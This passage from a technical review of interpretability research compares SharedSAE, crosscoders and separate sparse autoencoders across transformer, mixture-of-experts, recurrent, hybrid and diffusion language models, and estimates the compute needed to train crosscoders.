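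The crosscoder did worst by a wide margin, but its score is hard to generalize from. Ognev and colleagues wrote their own implementation and trained it on the same data as SharedSAE. They say they checked it against published numbers, but they don't report which loss they used or how they scaled the activations. Both choices matter a great deal when the models' activations differ so widely in scale.

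The crosscoder does worst on Gemma-3. With raw activations and an ordinary squared error, Gemma-3 would probably have dominated the loss, and the other three models would have had the poor reconstructions. SPARC, which scales every activation to length 1, also does worst on Gemma-3, so rescaling may have been part of the crosscoder's problem too.

The crosscoder also has a harder task because it gives each latent one strength for all four models. It therefore describes four activations with 128 numbers, while SharedSAE uses 128 for each model, or 512 in total. This could explain some of the gap on Qwen3, Llama and OLMo, where nothing seems to have gone wrong. Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoder explained slightly more of the variance in two larger models from different families than SharedSAE does in these four, although it used a larger dictionary and more active latents. The baseline's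 failure on Gemma-3 therefore doesn't show that crosscoders in general can't span four families.

### Agreement when each model selects alone

A common test of whether two models share a latent is to correlate its strength in one with its strength in the other over many tokens. Joint selection inflates this correlation because the same choice of active latents applies to both models. Suppose a latent is active on the same 20 of 1,000 tokens in both. In each model, its strength is 1 on half of these tokens and 3 on the other half, with no relation between the models. The correlation is zero over the 20 tokens but about 0.80 over all 1,000, because the latent's strength is zero in both models on the other 980.

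Under solo selection, the models can disagree about when a latent is active. These are the median correlations across the latents in each dictionary:

| | Joint selection | Solo selection |
|---|---|---|
| SharedSAE | 0.901 | 0.785 |
| SPARC | 0.937 | 0.000 |
| Universal SAE | Not applicable | 0.000 |
| Separate SAEs, best match for each latent | Not applicable | 0.428 |

SPARC looks better than SharedSAE when the models select latents together, but far worse when each model selects its own. In the second setting, SharedSAE scores 1.8 times as high as separate SAEs, even though the matching pairs every latent with its best available partner.

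Much of that advantage may come from avoiding the instability of SAE training. When Ognev and colleagues matched two SAEs trained on Qwen3 with different random seeds, the median correlation was only 0.770. SharedSAE's latents therefore agree across four model families about as well as the latents of two ordinary SAEs agree within one model, which is a good result for a dictionary meant to be reused. Because changing the seed alone lowers the correlation, the low score for separate SAEs is weak evidence that the models themselves have different features.

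SPARC's overall median correlation of zero overstates how badly it failed. When each model selected its own latents, Gemma-3 used only 7,719, while OLMo used 31,097. In pairs that include Gemma-3, the median correlation was between 0.74 and 0.77, because only latents that Gemma-3 uses are counted. The other pairs include thousands of rarely active latents with no correlation, which bring the overall median to zero. The compared dictionaries also had different amounts of training, with eight passes through the data for SPARC, 32 for the universal SAE and about 60 for SharedSAE.

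A token-by-token comparison gives a more moderate result. When the four models each selected their own 128 latents, they shared an average of 59 under SharedSAE and 49 under SPARC, compared with about 3 expected by chance. Using only those 59 shared latents, SharedSAE reached an FVE of 0.725, nearly as high as the 0.746 it reached when each model used its own 59 strongest latents.

Any two of SharedSAE's models shared about 78 of 128 active latents, or 61%. The figure was about 75% in the common space that Kim and colleagues built, but the comparison is rough because Kim's team used only 32 active latents and excluded models that were hard to align. Ognev and colleagues did not test the Kim team's approach and mistakenly say that it trains no sparse dictionary.

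The selection rule also matters in tests that reconstruct one model's activations from another's. Ognev and colleagues report that SharedSAE beats a linear map between raw activations on all twelve ordered pairs of models, with an average FVE of 0.726 against 0.610. But SharedSAE uses the target model in the joint selection and uses the target's scores to convert between scales, while the linear map uses only the source activation. The result doesn't show whether a joint dictionary is better than separate dictionaries joined by a map.

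Another version of the test did not use the receiving model's own strengths. One model alone selected the latents, a fixed factor converted their strengths, and the other model's decoder produced an activation that replaced its real one. On the 0-to-1 scale for preserved predictions, the results were between 0.92 and 0.96, compared with 0.95 to 0.97 when the receiving model supplied its own strengths. However, the divergence from the unaltered model's probabilities roughly doubled. This is the best evidence in the study that the four models' latents correspond, because the latents had to be useful in a model that played no part in choosing them.

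### Whether labels and effects carry over

The practical aim is to label each latent once. A language model wrote one description for each of 100 sampled latents, based on the text where the models' combined scores were highest. An automated test then scored how clearly each description identified its latent in each model. Only about 17% of the descriptions scored at least 0.9 in at least one model. These averaged 0.85 across all four models, including those where they had scored at least 0.9.

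Few descriptions passed, but sharing the dictionary doesn't seem to be the reason. When judged one model at a time, SharedSAE's descriptions passed about 11% of the time, compared with 4% to 10% for separate SAEs. Good descriptions usually transfer between models, but the evidence for this comes from fewer than 20 latents, and the procedure leaves most of the dictionary without a reliable description.

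In another test, Ognev and colleagues labeled each of 90 latents four times, each time using only one model's strongest examples. All four labels described the same concept for 88 of the latents. The researchers had picked most of the candidates because they were widely used and strongly correlated across models, so the labels for a typical latent would probably agree less often. Of the 90 latents, 24 concerned particular words, 51 phrases or grammar, and 15 abstract topics or styles of discourse.

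A latent can respond to the same text in two models and still affect their outputs differently. To test this, the researchers added a latent's direction to each model's activations and listed the 30 tokens whose scores rose most. Two models typically shared 19% of these tokens, compared with none for mismatched latents. This measure doesn't count translations as matches. For example, a latent for geological layers promoted English words such as "sedimentary" in Gemma-3 and the Chinese equivalents in Qwen3.

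They also steered all four models with 12 labeled latents. When a latent was set to twice its usual strong activation, the share of continuations that expressed the concept rose by 30 to 42 percentage points, though the text became less coherent. Random latents at the same strength changed that share by at most four points. Latents for broad topics such as geology worked well, but latents that detect particular words, such as the names of months, never made any model produce those words. A latent's label therefore gives some indication of what it does in another model, but someone who wants to steer that model would have to test the latent there.

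### Attaching new models to a frozen dictionary

If the latents have stable meanings, a newly released model should be able to use them without changing anything for the other models. To add a model, Ognev and colleagues freeze the original encoders and decoders and train a new encoder and decoder for it. The original models jointly select the active latents in half of the training steps, and the new model alone selects them in the other half.

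They first held out each of the four models in turn, trained a dictionary on the other three, and then attached the held-out model to it. They also attached three more models to the dictionary trained on all four. The table gives each model's FVE under solo selection as a share of the FVE its own SAE achieved.

| Attached model | Share of its own SAE's FVE |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.98 |
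| OLMo-2-1B | 0.98 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.98 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, which uses linear attention in three of every four blocks | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 1.01 |
| Hunyuan-1.8B, from Tencent | 1.01 |

The four held-out models were compared with SAEs that, like the attached models, had trained for only eight passes through the data. They would score between 94% and 96% against the fully trained SAEs in the earlier table. Qwen3.5's FVE was 0.779 with practice in selecting alone and only 0.349 without it.

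The new encoder and decoder are as large as those of an ordinary SAE and can learn any directions, which makes high reconstruction scores less surprising. Training freezes only the original models' weights and the numbering of the latents, so the method mainly saves the work of labeling the latents again. An ordinary SAE with its latents in random order would reconstruct the new model's activations just as well, but the existing labels would not match its latents.

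The latents also activated on the same text in the new models as in the original ones, which is the more informative result. Under solo selection, the median correlation with the original models was 0.785 for the held-out models, the same as in the dictionary trained on all four together. It was 0.784 for Qwen3.5 and 0.786 for the Llama instruct model. For Hunyuan, the researchers report correlations for six latents with known meanings. A latent for hypothetical "would" clauses had correlations of 0.96 to 0.98 with the original models, while one for programming operations had correlations of 0.67 to 0.77. The programming latent's label is less certain, because its strongest examples came from only eight or nine passages per original model.

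Attaching a model with an atlas-style linear map preserved the correlations fairly well, at 0.722 for the held-out Gemma-3 and 0.757 for Qwen3.5, but reached only 69% and 67% of the FVE of the models' own SAEs. A simple map may be enough to find where a known concept appears, but a trained encoder and decoder describe the whole activation better.

### What training for agreement leaves unproved

When each encoder selects latents separately, agreement is no longer guaranteed as it is with a joint choice, but training has still pushed the encoders toward it. The loss is lower when they give the same latents similar strengths, and attached models are trained partly to copy the original models' selections. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that training directly optimizes two of their three criteria for sharing: which latents the models select and how strongly. The loss does not include the third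 criterion, whether labels transfer.

The median correlation was still 0.72 on Wikipedia articles, a kind of text not used in training. So the encoders have learned to find the same properties in four different models' activations. But an encoder works much like a set of linear probes, and a probe can find information in an activation that the model never uses. If every model's activations indicate whether the current word is "free", training can create a shared latent for "free" even if the latent's direction has no special role in the models.

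Comparing decoder directions tests the models' similarity in a way that doesn't depend on which latents are active. Ognev and colleagues tested whether pairs of latents with similar directions in one model also have similar directions in another. For the latents that all four models use, the agreement was 0.31, compared with 0 for shuffled latents and 1 for identical arrangements. The models arrange these latents in related but clearly different ways, which fits the earlier finding that models are more alike in which items are close together than in the exact distances between them.

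SharedSAE is also poorly suited to finding differences between models. Among the latents that seemed to belong to one model, the researchers picked out 66 whose strengths had little or no measurable correlation with those in the other models. Only 24 of these, or 0.07% of the dictionary, responded in a single model, and 21 of the 24 belonged to Gemma-3. The loss penalizes exclusive latents because they don't help reconstruct the other models, so the low count doesn't show that the models have nearly identical features. Any differences may lie in the fifth of the variance that the dictionary leaves unexplained. Jiralerspong and Bricken, by contrast, reserved 10% of their crosscoder's latents as exclusive before training. Both percentages depend on the dictionary's design, so neither is an estimate of how much two model families differ.

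## Evidence from mixture-of-experts and recurrent models

The main experiment by Ognev and colleagues uses four models from different developers, but all are dense transformers. Much less evidence exists about models of different types. Researchers have compared dense models with mixtures of experts, and transformers with recurrent models, but mostly at small scale and mostly with a separate dictionary for each model.

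### A crosscoder for a dense and a mixture-of-experts model

*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (March 2026) is the most direct test of whether experts change what a model represents. It compares two five-layer models trained from scratch on the same text, about a billion tokens of scientific papers, code and simple stories. One model is dense and the other is a mixture of experts (MoE), and both use the same number of parameters for each token. A BatchTopK crosscoder with designated shared latents, trained on the outputs of the third layer, explained about 87% of the variance.

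They sorted the latents with a variant of the relative decoder norm:

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\|d_i^{\text{dense}}\| - \|d_i^{\text{MoE}}\|}{\max\left(\|d_i^{\text{dense}}\|, \|d_i^{\text{MoE}}\|\right)} + 1\right)$$

| Group | Range of Δ | Latents | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoE-only | 0 to 0.3 | 910 | 4% |
| Shared | 0.3 to 0.7 | 18,940 | 82% |
| Dense-only | 0.7 to 1 | 3,226 | 14% |

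The researchers conclude that the MoE learns fewer but more specialized features. The counts are weak evidence for this. A latent with a decoder length of 1 in the MoE and 0.6 in the dense model has a Δ of 0.3, so a latent can write into the dense model at almost 60% of its strength in the MoE and still count as MoE-only. Minder and colleagues set this cutoff at 20%. The latents also didn't form three clear groups, unlike those for a base model and its fine-tuned version, so moving the cutoffs would change the counts. The paper doesn't mention rescaling the activations. Without rescaling, if the dense model's activations were 1.7 times as long as the MoE's, a feature that both models represent equally would count as dense-only.

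The shared latents are just as hard to interpret. In an ordinary crosscoder, which the researchers tried first, many of them had decoder vectors at nearly right angles in the two models. This is expected even for perfectly shared features, because models trained from separate random starts have unrelated coordinates. The researchers, however, took it as a sign that the crosscoder was overstating what the models share.

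In the final crosscoder, some shared latents had exactly opposite directions in the two models. The designated shared latents might explain this, since each writes the same vector into both models. Suppose a feature is (1, 0) in the dense model and (0, 1) in the MoE. A designated latent can write (0.5, 0.5) into both, and an ordinary latent can then add (0.5, −0.5) in the dense model and (−0.5, 0.5) in the MoE. The ordinary latent counts as shared because its vectors have the same length in both models, although it only corrects the designated latent's error. Unrelated coordinates can't explain the opposite directions, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost never opposite.

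This would also fit the researchers' trouble with the penalty. Earlier work on fine-tuned models set the penalty on designated latents at 0.1 to 0.2 times the ordinary one. Here, those values led to poor reconstructions, and the researchers needed a ratio of about 0.7. A very low penalty on these latents makes the crosscoder more likely to write the same vector into two models that need different ones. The researchers also chose the higher ratio because it separated model-specific latents better, so the split partly reflects their tuning.

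MoE-only latents were active more often than shared ones, and dense-only latents less often. This is odd if the MoE model has more specialized features, because a specialized latent should rarely be active. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive latents with high activity often combined several unrelated concepts, which may have happened here too. The researchers haven't yet examined what the latents respond to. They also didn't train a crosscoder on two dense models with different random seeds, which would show how many exclusive latents appear even when the architecture is the same.

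*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) provides independent evidence that experts change how models store features. It reports that MoEs have less superposition than dense models of the same size, and that individual experts represent features more cleanly. A crosscoder that reads a layer's combined output would miss much of this, because the output doesn't record which expert contributed what.

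GPT-OSS-20B is also a mixture of experts, so Jiralerspong and Bricken had already trained a crosscoder on a full-size MoE and a dense model. But the two models also differ in developer, tokenizer and training data, which makes it impossible to attribute any differences in their features to the experts.

### Matching latents between Mamba and a transformer

For recurrent models, the best-controlled comparison is still *Towards Universality*, from 2024. It compares Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M. Both use the same tokenizer and learned from the same text, so the main difference between them is their design. The researchers trained a separate SAE with 24,576 latents on the residual stream after every layer, which gave 12 SAEs for Pythia and 24 for Mamba. They ran a million tokens of web text through both models and, for each Pythia latent $i$, looked for the Mamba latent $j$ whose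 strength correlated with it most closely:

$$\rho_i = \max_j \, \mathrm{corr}\big(f_i^{\text{Pythia}}, f_j^{\text{Mamba}}\big)$$

The average was 0.74. Even two SAEs trained on the same model differ in many of their latents, so interpreting this average requires a baseline, and the study provides two good ones.

| Pythia's latents matched with | What differs | Average best correlation |
|---|---|---|
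| New SAEs on the same Pythia model | SAE training | 0.81 |
| SAEs on a Pythia model with another random seed | SAE and model training | 0.76 |
| SAEs on Mamba | SAE training, model training and design | 0.74 |

The average correlation fell short of 1 mostly because the SAEs were retrained. A new model seed lowered the average by another 0.05, and replacing the transformer with Mamba lowered it by only 0.02. To isolate the effect of architecture on individual latents, the researchers subtracted each latent's best correlation in the second Pythia model from its best correlation in Mamba. The difference was close to zero for more than 60% of latents and between −0.22 and 0.14 for 90%. Over 30% of Pythia's latents had a Mamba counterpart with a correlation above 0.95. When the researchers matched individual neurons in the same way, they found almost no similarity, so the agreement appears only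 after the SAEs have separated the features.

The comparison somewhat favors Mamba, which has twice as many layers as Pythia and therefore twice as many SAEs. Each Pythia latent had about 590,000 candidate matches in Mamba but only 295,000 in the second Pythia model. The best match tends to be closer when there are more candidates, so the true effect of architecture is probably a little larger than 0.02.

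The latents that matched most closely were the simplest ones, such as those for a single word or punctuation mark. Both models receive those tokens directly, so we would expect both to represent them. Latents for more complex patterns typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, even when the matched latents seemed to respond to the same theme. But complex latents also matched less well between the two Pythia models, so their lower scores aren't evidence of a difference between architectures.

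Matching latents usually appeared at similar relative depths, with Pythia's layer 3 corresponding to about layer 6 in Mamba. The pattern was looser when matching from Mamba to Pythia, where Mamba's first seven layers mostly matched Pythia's first three. The researchers repeated the study with RWKV, another recurrent design, and got similar results with slightly lower correlations.

### An induction circuit with a delay

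Two models could have the same features and still compute with them differently. *Towards Universality* tests this possibility on induction. If a text contains the invented name "Marlow Finch" and later "Marlow" alone, a model can use the earlier mention to predict "Finch". In a transformer, one attention head copies information about "Marlow" to the position of "Finch". When "Marlow" reappears, a second head finds the position that carries this information and retrieves "Finch" from it.

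Mamba has no attention heads, so the researchers used *path patching* to look for the equivalent. This technique replaces the activations on one route through the model with those from an altered text and measures how much the score of the correct next token drops. Replacing the recurrent state at layer 17 lowered the score by 8 to 10 points. No other layer had an effect much larger than 2 points.

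The information about "Finch" entered this state one token after "Finch". The short convolution before each recurrent step mixes a token with the three before it. At the word after "Finch", the convolution combines "Marlow" and "Finch", and the model stores the pair. The algorithm is therefore much the same as in a transformer, but with a delay of one token. The researchers found a similar delay in a task about who receives an object, and they don't know why it occurs. They compared the two circuits by inspection and did not measure the similarity between them.

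A delay like this could be a problem for crosscoders, which pair activations at the same token. If the delay also occurred in the residual stream, the same concept would be active on neighboring tokens in the two models and could appear as two latents, each exclusive to one model. The matching study also compares token by token, and its high correlations suggest that this is uncommon.

### What the 99.98% figure measures

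Nagaraj and colleagues (2026) make a much stronger claim about Mamba in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*. They report that 99.98% of the latents from a middle layer of Mamba-130m align with a latent from a middle layer of Pythia-70m.

They recorded only whether each latent was active on each of 10 million tokens of Wikipedia text. For every Mamba latent $m$ and Pythia latent $p$, they calculated the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens where both are active divided by the number where at least one is:

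$$J(m, p) = \frac{|A_m \cap A_p|}{|A_m \cup A_p|}$$

Each Mamba latent's score is its highest similarity to any Pythia latent, and a score above 0.35 counts as aligned. Two latents that are each active on 100 tokens, 52 of them in common, have a similarity of 52/148, or 0.35. Almost half of the tokens that activate one latent in an "aligned" pair can therefore fail to activate the other. The study found no close matches. The highest score for any of the 12,288 Mamba latents was 0.412, which would correspond to 58 tokens in common in the same example.

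The researchers set the cutoff after seeing that all the scores lay between 0.234 and 0.412, and they acknowledge that the categories only describe their own data. They had no baseline from random pairs, another Pythia model or a second SAE on the same model. Chance could produce scores in this range if the latents were active often enough. For example, a Pythia latent active on every token would have a similarity of 0.37 with any Mamba latent active on 37% of tokens. Latents in a sparse dictionary should be active much less often, but the researchers counted any strength above zero as active and did not report how often the latents were active.

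The narrow range of scores is suspicious. In the 2024 study, latents for single tokens matched almost perfectly and obscure ones hardly matched at all. If the new method had measured the same kind of agreement, its scores should have varied similarly.

Nagaraj and colleagues examined the three latents that fell below the cutoff. One responded to the "External links" heading in Wikipedia articles and one to separators in web addresses. The third responded to timestamps, web addresses and hyphens, while its closest match in Pythia responded only to timestamps. The researchers hypothesize that Mamba's fixed-size state forces it to combine rare kinds of formatting. But the Mamba dictionary had fewer than half as many latents as the Pythia one, and a smaller dictionary would also tend to combine them. The study adds little to the evidence for or against shared features.

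### Dictionaries for the recurrent state

All these comparisons use the residual stream, but a recurrent model passes information from one token to the next through its state. In Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer used in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, the state is a matrix $S_t$ that the layer updates at every token:

$$S_t = \alpha_t\left(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top\right) S_{t-1} + \beta_t\, k_t v_t^\top$$

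The last term stores a value $v_t$ under a key $k_t$, after the bracket removes part of what the state held under that key. $\alpha_t$ controls how quickly old content fades, and $\beta_t$ sets the strength of the update. The layer reads the state by multiplying it by a query.

Suppose the state is empty, the key is (1, 0), the value is (3, 4) and $\beta_t$ is 1. The layer then writes

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 4 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

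A query of (1, 0) returns (3, 4), but if the current token's query is (0, 1), the layer returns (0, 0) and adds nothing about the stored value to the residual stream, although the state contains it. A dictionary for the residual stream might detect the information before the layer stores it and again when a later token retrieves it, but it has no latent for the information while it is only in the state. A transformer's stored keys and values present a similar problem.

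Most SAE work on recurrent models has this limit. Some of it is also not designed to separate features in superposition. For example, the SAE for Mamba-130M in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) has only 230 latents for 768-dimensional activations.

*WriteSAE*, which Jack Young published in May 2026, is a dictionary for the recurrent state. Each latent's decoder is a matrix of the form $v_i w_i^\top$, the same form as one of the model's own writes. The decoder needs only 256 numbers, compared with 16,384 for an unrestricted matrix of the same size. More importantly, a latent can replace a single write, which makes a causal test possible. Young replaced the write that Qwen3.5-0.8B made at one token with the most active latent, let the model continue, and compared its output probabilities with those of the unaltered model.

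The latent did less damage than deleting the write in 92.4% of 4,851 cases, and a random matrix usually did more damage than either. But doing less damage than deletion is a weak test. The typical disturbance with the latent was still more than 70% as large as with deletion in two of the three layers tested, and 37% as large in the third.

The method also worked on Mamba-2, but only after Young changed the decoder to fit that model's update. Substituting the latent then worked better than deletion in 88% of cases. The results were no better than chance on RWKV-7 and on a larger Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters, even though the dictionary reconstructed the larger Qwen model's state more accurately than the smaller one's. Accurate reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee latents that can replace the model's own computation. When Young retrained the dictionary with a different random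 seed, fewer than 1% of the latents reappeared in nearly the same form.

The special decoder wasn't necessary on the small Qwen3.5 model, where an ordinary SAE did equally well when Young reduced its latents to the right form after training. On Mamba-2, the special decoder did about 6.5 percentage points better.

WriteSAE gives access to information that a crosscoder on the residual stream could miss. It is less general, though, because each kind of recurrent layer needs its own form of decoder and a transformer has no recurrent state to compare. A joint dictionary for a transformer and a recurrent model could list what both represent at each token without showing how either model retains it.

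### Hybrid models

Many newer models combine recurrent and attention layers, including Qwen3.5, where three of every four layers are recurrent. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), removing the recurrent layers multiplies the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by more than 35,000, while removing the attention layers multiplies it by about 82. Most of the processing therefore depends on the recurrent layers. Ognev and colleagues still attached a Qwen3.5 model to their frozen dictionary about as successfully as they attached a transformer, which suggests that the residual streams of hybrids and transformers contain much of the same information.

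The stored states of two hybrid models may be easier to relate than their activations. *LatentPort* (2026) transfers what a 4-billion-parameter hybrid has stored about a text to a 9-billion-parameter hybrid, so that the larger model can continue without processing the text itself. For the attention layers, applying a learned map to the stored keys and values lowered the larger model's prediction loss by an average of 0.07 compared with copying them unchanged. For the recurrent state, a learned map raised the loss by 0.03 compared with copying, although it had a lower reconstruction error. The two models' recurrent states seem to use similar coordinates, which would be unlikely for models from different families.

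### Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models differ from ordinary ones mainly in how they are trained and how they generate text. They start with masked tokens and fill them in over several steps, and they attend to the text on both sides of each position. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained separate SAEs on two diffusion models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, and on two ordinary transformers of similar size, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B.

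The researchers had to change the training procedure for the SAEs, but not the SAE equations. The same position in the same text has different activations depending on which tokens are masked, so they trained one SAE on masked positions and another on unmasked ones. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), which covers four diffusion models, samples activations across all masking rates for the same reason.

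The resulting SAEs worked well. Replacing an early layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction sometimes improved the diffusion models' predictions, which rarely happened in the ordinary models. Steering was also often more effective in the diffusion models, especially in the deepest layers. But the researchers could steer the same text at each of 30 steps in those models, so the stronger effect is not clear evidence that their latents are better.

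Wang and colleagues did not train a joint dictionary, and it isn't obvious how to pair the two models' activations for one. An ordinary model's activation at a token depends only on that token and the text before it. A diffusion model's activation at an unmasked position also depends on later words, so features of those words would look exclusive to the diffusion model. At a masked position, the diffusion model's input lacks the token that the ordinary model receives.

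The choice of models would also matter. *DiffRetriever* (2026) notes that Dream started from the weights of Qwen2.5, whereas LLaDA was trained from scratch. Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, found that Dream's representations still behave like those of an autoregressive model, while LLaDA's draw more on the whole text and change less across the early layers. Training a crosscoder on Qwen2.5 and Dream would therefore be more like comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version than comparing models of different designs.

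### The missing crosscoder

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a crosscoder trained jointly on a transformer and a non-transformer language model. The closest substitute is a shared space without sparse latents. Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *NinaXander*, built one for RWKV-4-Raven-7B, a recurrent model, and Tulu-Pythia-6.9b, a transformer. Each model $m$ has an encoder $E_m$, which turns an activation into a vector $z_m$ of 4,096 numbers, and a decoder $D_m$, which turns it back. Apart from some noise added before decoding, the training loss is

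$$\mathcal{L} = \|D_A(z_A) - x_A\|^2 + \|D_B(z_B) - x_B\|^2 + \|z_A - z_B\|^2$$

The last term pulls the two models' vectors for the same token together. The loss never trains one model's decoder on the other model's vectors, so translating between the models tests something that was not trained directly. The translation explained 56% of the variance in Pythia's activations and 59% in RWKV's, compared with 71% and 70% when each model's own vectors were the input. With tokens paired at random, translation did worse than predicting the average activation.

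In a sample of five layers, a plain affine map explained 49% and 54% of the variance, nearly as much as the trained space, which explained 56% and 58%. Linear maps between the four transformer families in the SharedSAE study averaged 61%. The gap is small, but this pair was easier to align because both models have the same tokenizer, width and number of layers, and their base versions were trained on the same text.

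Kotama and colleagues also stitched the two models together. With five layers of Pythia followed by 27 of RWKV, accuracy on multiple-choice questions was not significantly different from RWKV's alone. This was an easy test, since most of the layers came from RWKV. No combination matched Pythia. Predictions became much worse on Wikipedia articles, possibly because the shared space was trained on only 2,075 short instruction texts.

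Before any training, layer $j$ of RWKV was most similar to layer $j$ of Pythia in only 2 of 32 cases, whereas the layers of Mamba and Pythia matched in a more orderly way. But the similarity measure gave low values for almost every pair of RWKV and Pythia layers, so it may be a poor guide here. Kotama and colleagues say their results don't show that the two models share a general semantic space. And because the shared vectors aren't sparse, they can't show which individual features the two models have in common.

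## What one crosscoder costs to train

The compute needed to train a crosscoder on two models' residual streams depends on the length of the activation vectors, the number of latents and the amount of text. The same few formulas therefore apply to any pair of models, whether they have attention, experts or recurrent layers. A model's architecture mainly affects the compute needed to run it and collect the activations.

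### Formulas for size, computation and storage

Let $F$ be the number of latents and $D$ the total width, which is the widths of all the layers and models that the crosscoder covers, added up. Each latent has one encoder weight and one decoder weight for each of these $D$ numbers, so the number of parameters is

$$P \approx 2FD$$

The offsets add only about $F + D$ parameters. The same calculation applies to SharedSAE, which also has an encoder and a decoder for each model. Three of its four models have a width of 2,048 and the fourth has a width of 1,152, for a total of 7,296. With 32,768 latents, that gives about 478 million parameters, and Ognev and colleagues report 478.4 million.

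Training on $T$ tokens, or $T$ matched sets of tokens if there are several models, takes about

$$C \approx 6PT$$

arithmetic operations. *Memory^3* (2024), a paper on language-model design, explains where the 6 comes from. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the weights costs twice as much again, which triples the total. The formula assumes that the software does the arithmetic for every latent on every token, although most latents are inactive. Software that skips the inactive ones needs less.

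If researchers save the activations to disk, they need

$$S = T_{\text{stored}} \times D \times b$$

bytes, where $b$ is the number of bytes per number, usually 2. Training can go through the stored activations more than once, so $T$ may be larger than $T_{\text{stored}}$. Computing the activations in the first place takes about 2 operations per token for each parameter that the models use. A mixture-of-experts model is cheaper to run than a dense model of the same size because it uses only some of its parameters on each token.

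With the amount of text fixed, the costs grow as follows:

| Change | Training computation and memory for weights | Stored activations | Latents to label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the width, same number of latents | ×2 | ×2 | Same |
| Twice the width and twice the latents | ×4 | ×2 | ×2 |
| Twice as many layers covered | ×2 | ×2 | Same |
| Twice as many models | ×2 | ×2 | Same |
| Twice the latents, same models | ×2 | Same | ×2 |

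The second row usually applies to larger models, because researchers tend to choose the number of latents as a multiple of the width. This multiple is called the expansion factor. When it is fixed, training compute grows with the square of the width.

### The Llama and Qwen crosscoder

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B both have a width of 4,096, so $D$ is 8,192. Jiralerspong and Bricken used an expansion factor of 32, which gives 131,072 latents and

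$$P \approx 2 \times 131{,}072 \times 8{,}192 \approx 2.1 \text{ billion}$$

parameters. Their 100 million pairs of activations take up about 1.6 terabytes at 16 bits per number. Training used 100,000 batches of 2,048 pairs, or about two passes through the data, which comes to $2.6 \times 10^{18}$ operations. Running both language models on the text takes up to $3.2 \times 10^{18}$, or about half that if the software stops at the middle layer, where the researchers recorded the activations.

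One GPU has enough memory to train a crosscoder of this size. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), training needs about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, their gradients and the optimizer's running averages. That comes to 34 gigabytes here, and an Nvidia H100, a GPU widely used for AI, has 80. Bayazit and colleagues also used a single 80-gigabyte GPU to fit each of their crosscoders for checkpoints with about a billion parameters.

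The formulas are much less reliable for predicting time. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses a working figure of 300 trillion operations per second for one GPU. At that speed, training the Llama and Qwen crosscoder would take about two and a half hours, and running the two models would take three hours. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that each training run took about 24 hours on one H100, and that collecting the activations for each pair of models took about 24 hours on three H100s.

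Two known causes explain a small part of the tenfold gap. The researchers computed some intermediate results twice to save memory, and the part of the loss that revives inactive latents added about 10%. The rest probably went into loading data, finding the strongest latents in each batch and other steps that the formula leaves out.

The gap is even larger in Demou and colleagues' study of crosscoders that cover eight layers of one model. A run on Pythia-1.4B took 30 hours on an H100, compared with an estimate of 1.5 hours. These times are for their redesigned crosscoder, but it has as many parameters as a standard one and takes less than 10% longer to train. Their results support the formula's prediction about width when comparing the two Pythia models. Pythia-1.4B is twice as wide as Pythia-410M, and with the same number of layers, latents and tokens, the time rose from 16 to 30 hours. But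 Gemma 2 2B, which is only 12.5% wider than Pythia-1.4B, took 42 hours, more than its width would predict. For a new project, scaling up from a measured run is safer than estimating the time from the GPU's speed.

Minder and colleagues report using less compute for smaller models. For Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, collecting activations took 8 hours on an H100 for each model, and training each crosscoder took 10 hours on an A100, an older GPU. For Llama 3.1 8B, they estimate two and a half to three times as much compute.

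In both comparisons of two models, collecting the activations took more GPU time than training one crosscoder. But researchers can reuse stored activations. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained six of their crosscoders on Llama and Qwen, counting the different seeds and partition sizes, so the GPU time spent on collection per crosscoder was much lower than the total. Computing activations during training and discarding them saves disk space but requires running the models again on every pass. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, supports both approaches. Its documentation describes storage as more efficient in practice, although it typically takes several terabytes.

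### An estimate for two much wider models

The last column below gives estimates for two models with a width of 16,384, the same as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The estimates come from the formulas, not from measurements of a training run. They assume the same expansion factor of 32, the same 100 million pairs and two passes, 16-bit activations, 16 bytes of memory per parameter, no compression, and no software that skips inactive latents.

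| | Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B | Two models of width 16,384 |
|---|---|---|
| Total width | 8,192 | 32,768 |
| Latents | 131,072 | 524,288 |
| Parameters | 2.1 billion | 34 billion |
| Memory for weights and optimizer | 34 GB | 550 GB |
| Stored activations | 1.6 TB | 6.6 TB |
| Training computation | 2.6 × 10¹⁸ | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ |

The 550 gigabytes would fill seven H100s before the software had loaded any activations. Splitting a dictionary across GPUs takes more engineering than running it on one. Gao and colleagues note that a sparse autoencoder has too few layers for some standard ways of dividing a large network, such as giving each GPU different layers. They also found that much of the memory was taken up by the strengths of all the latents, before the sparsity rule removes most of them.

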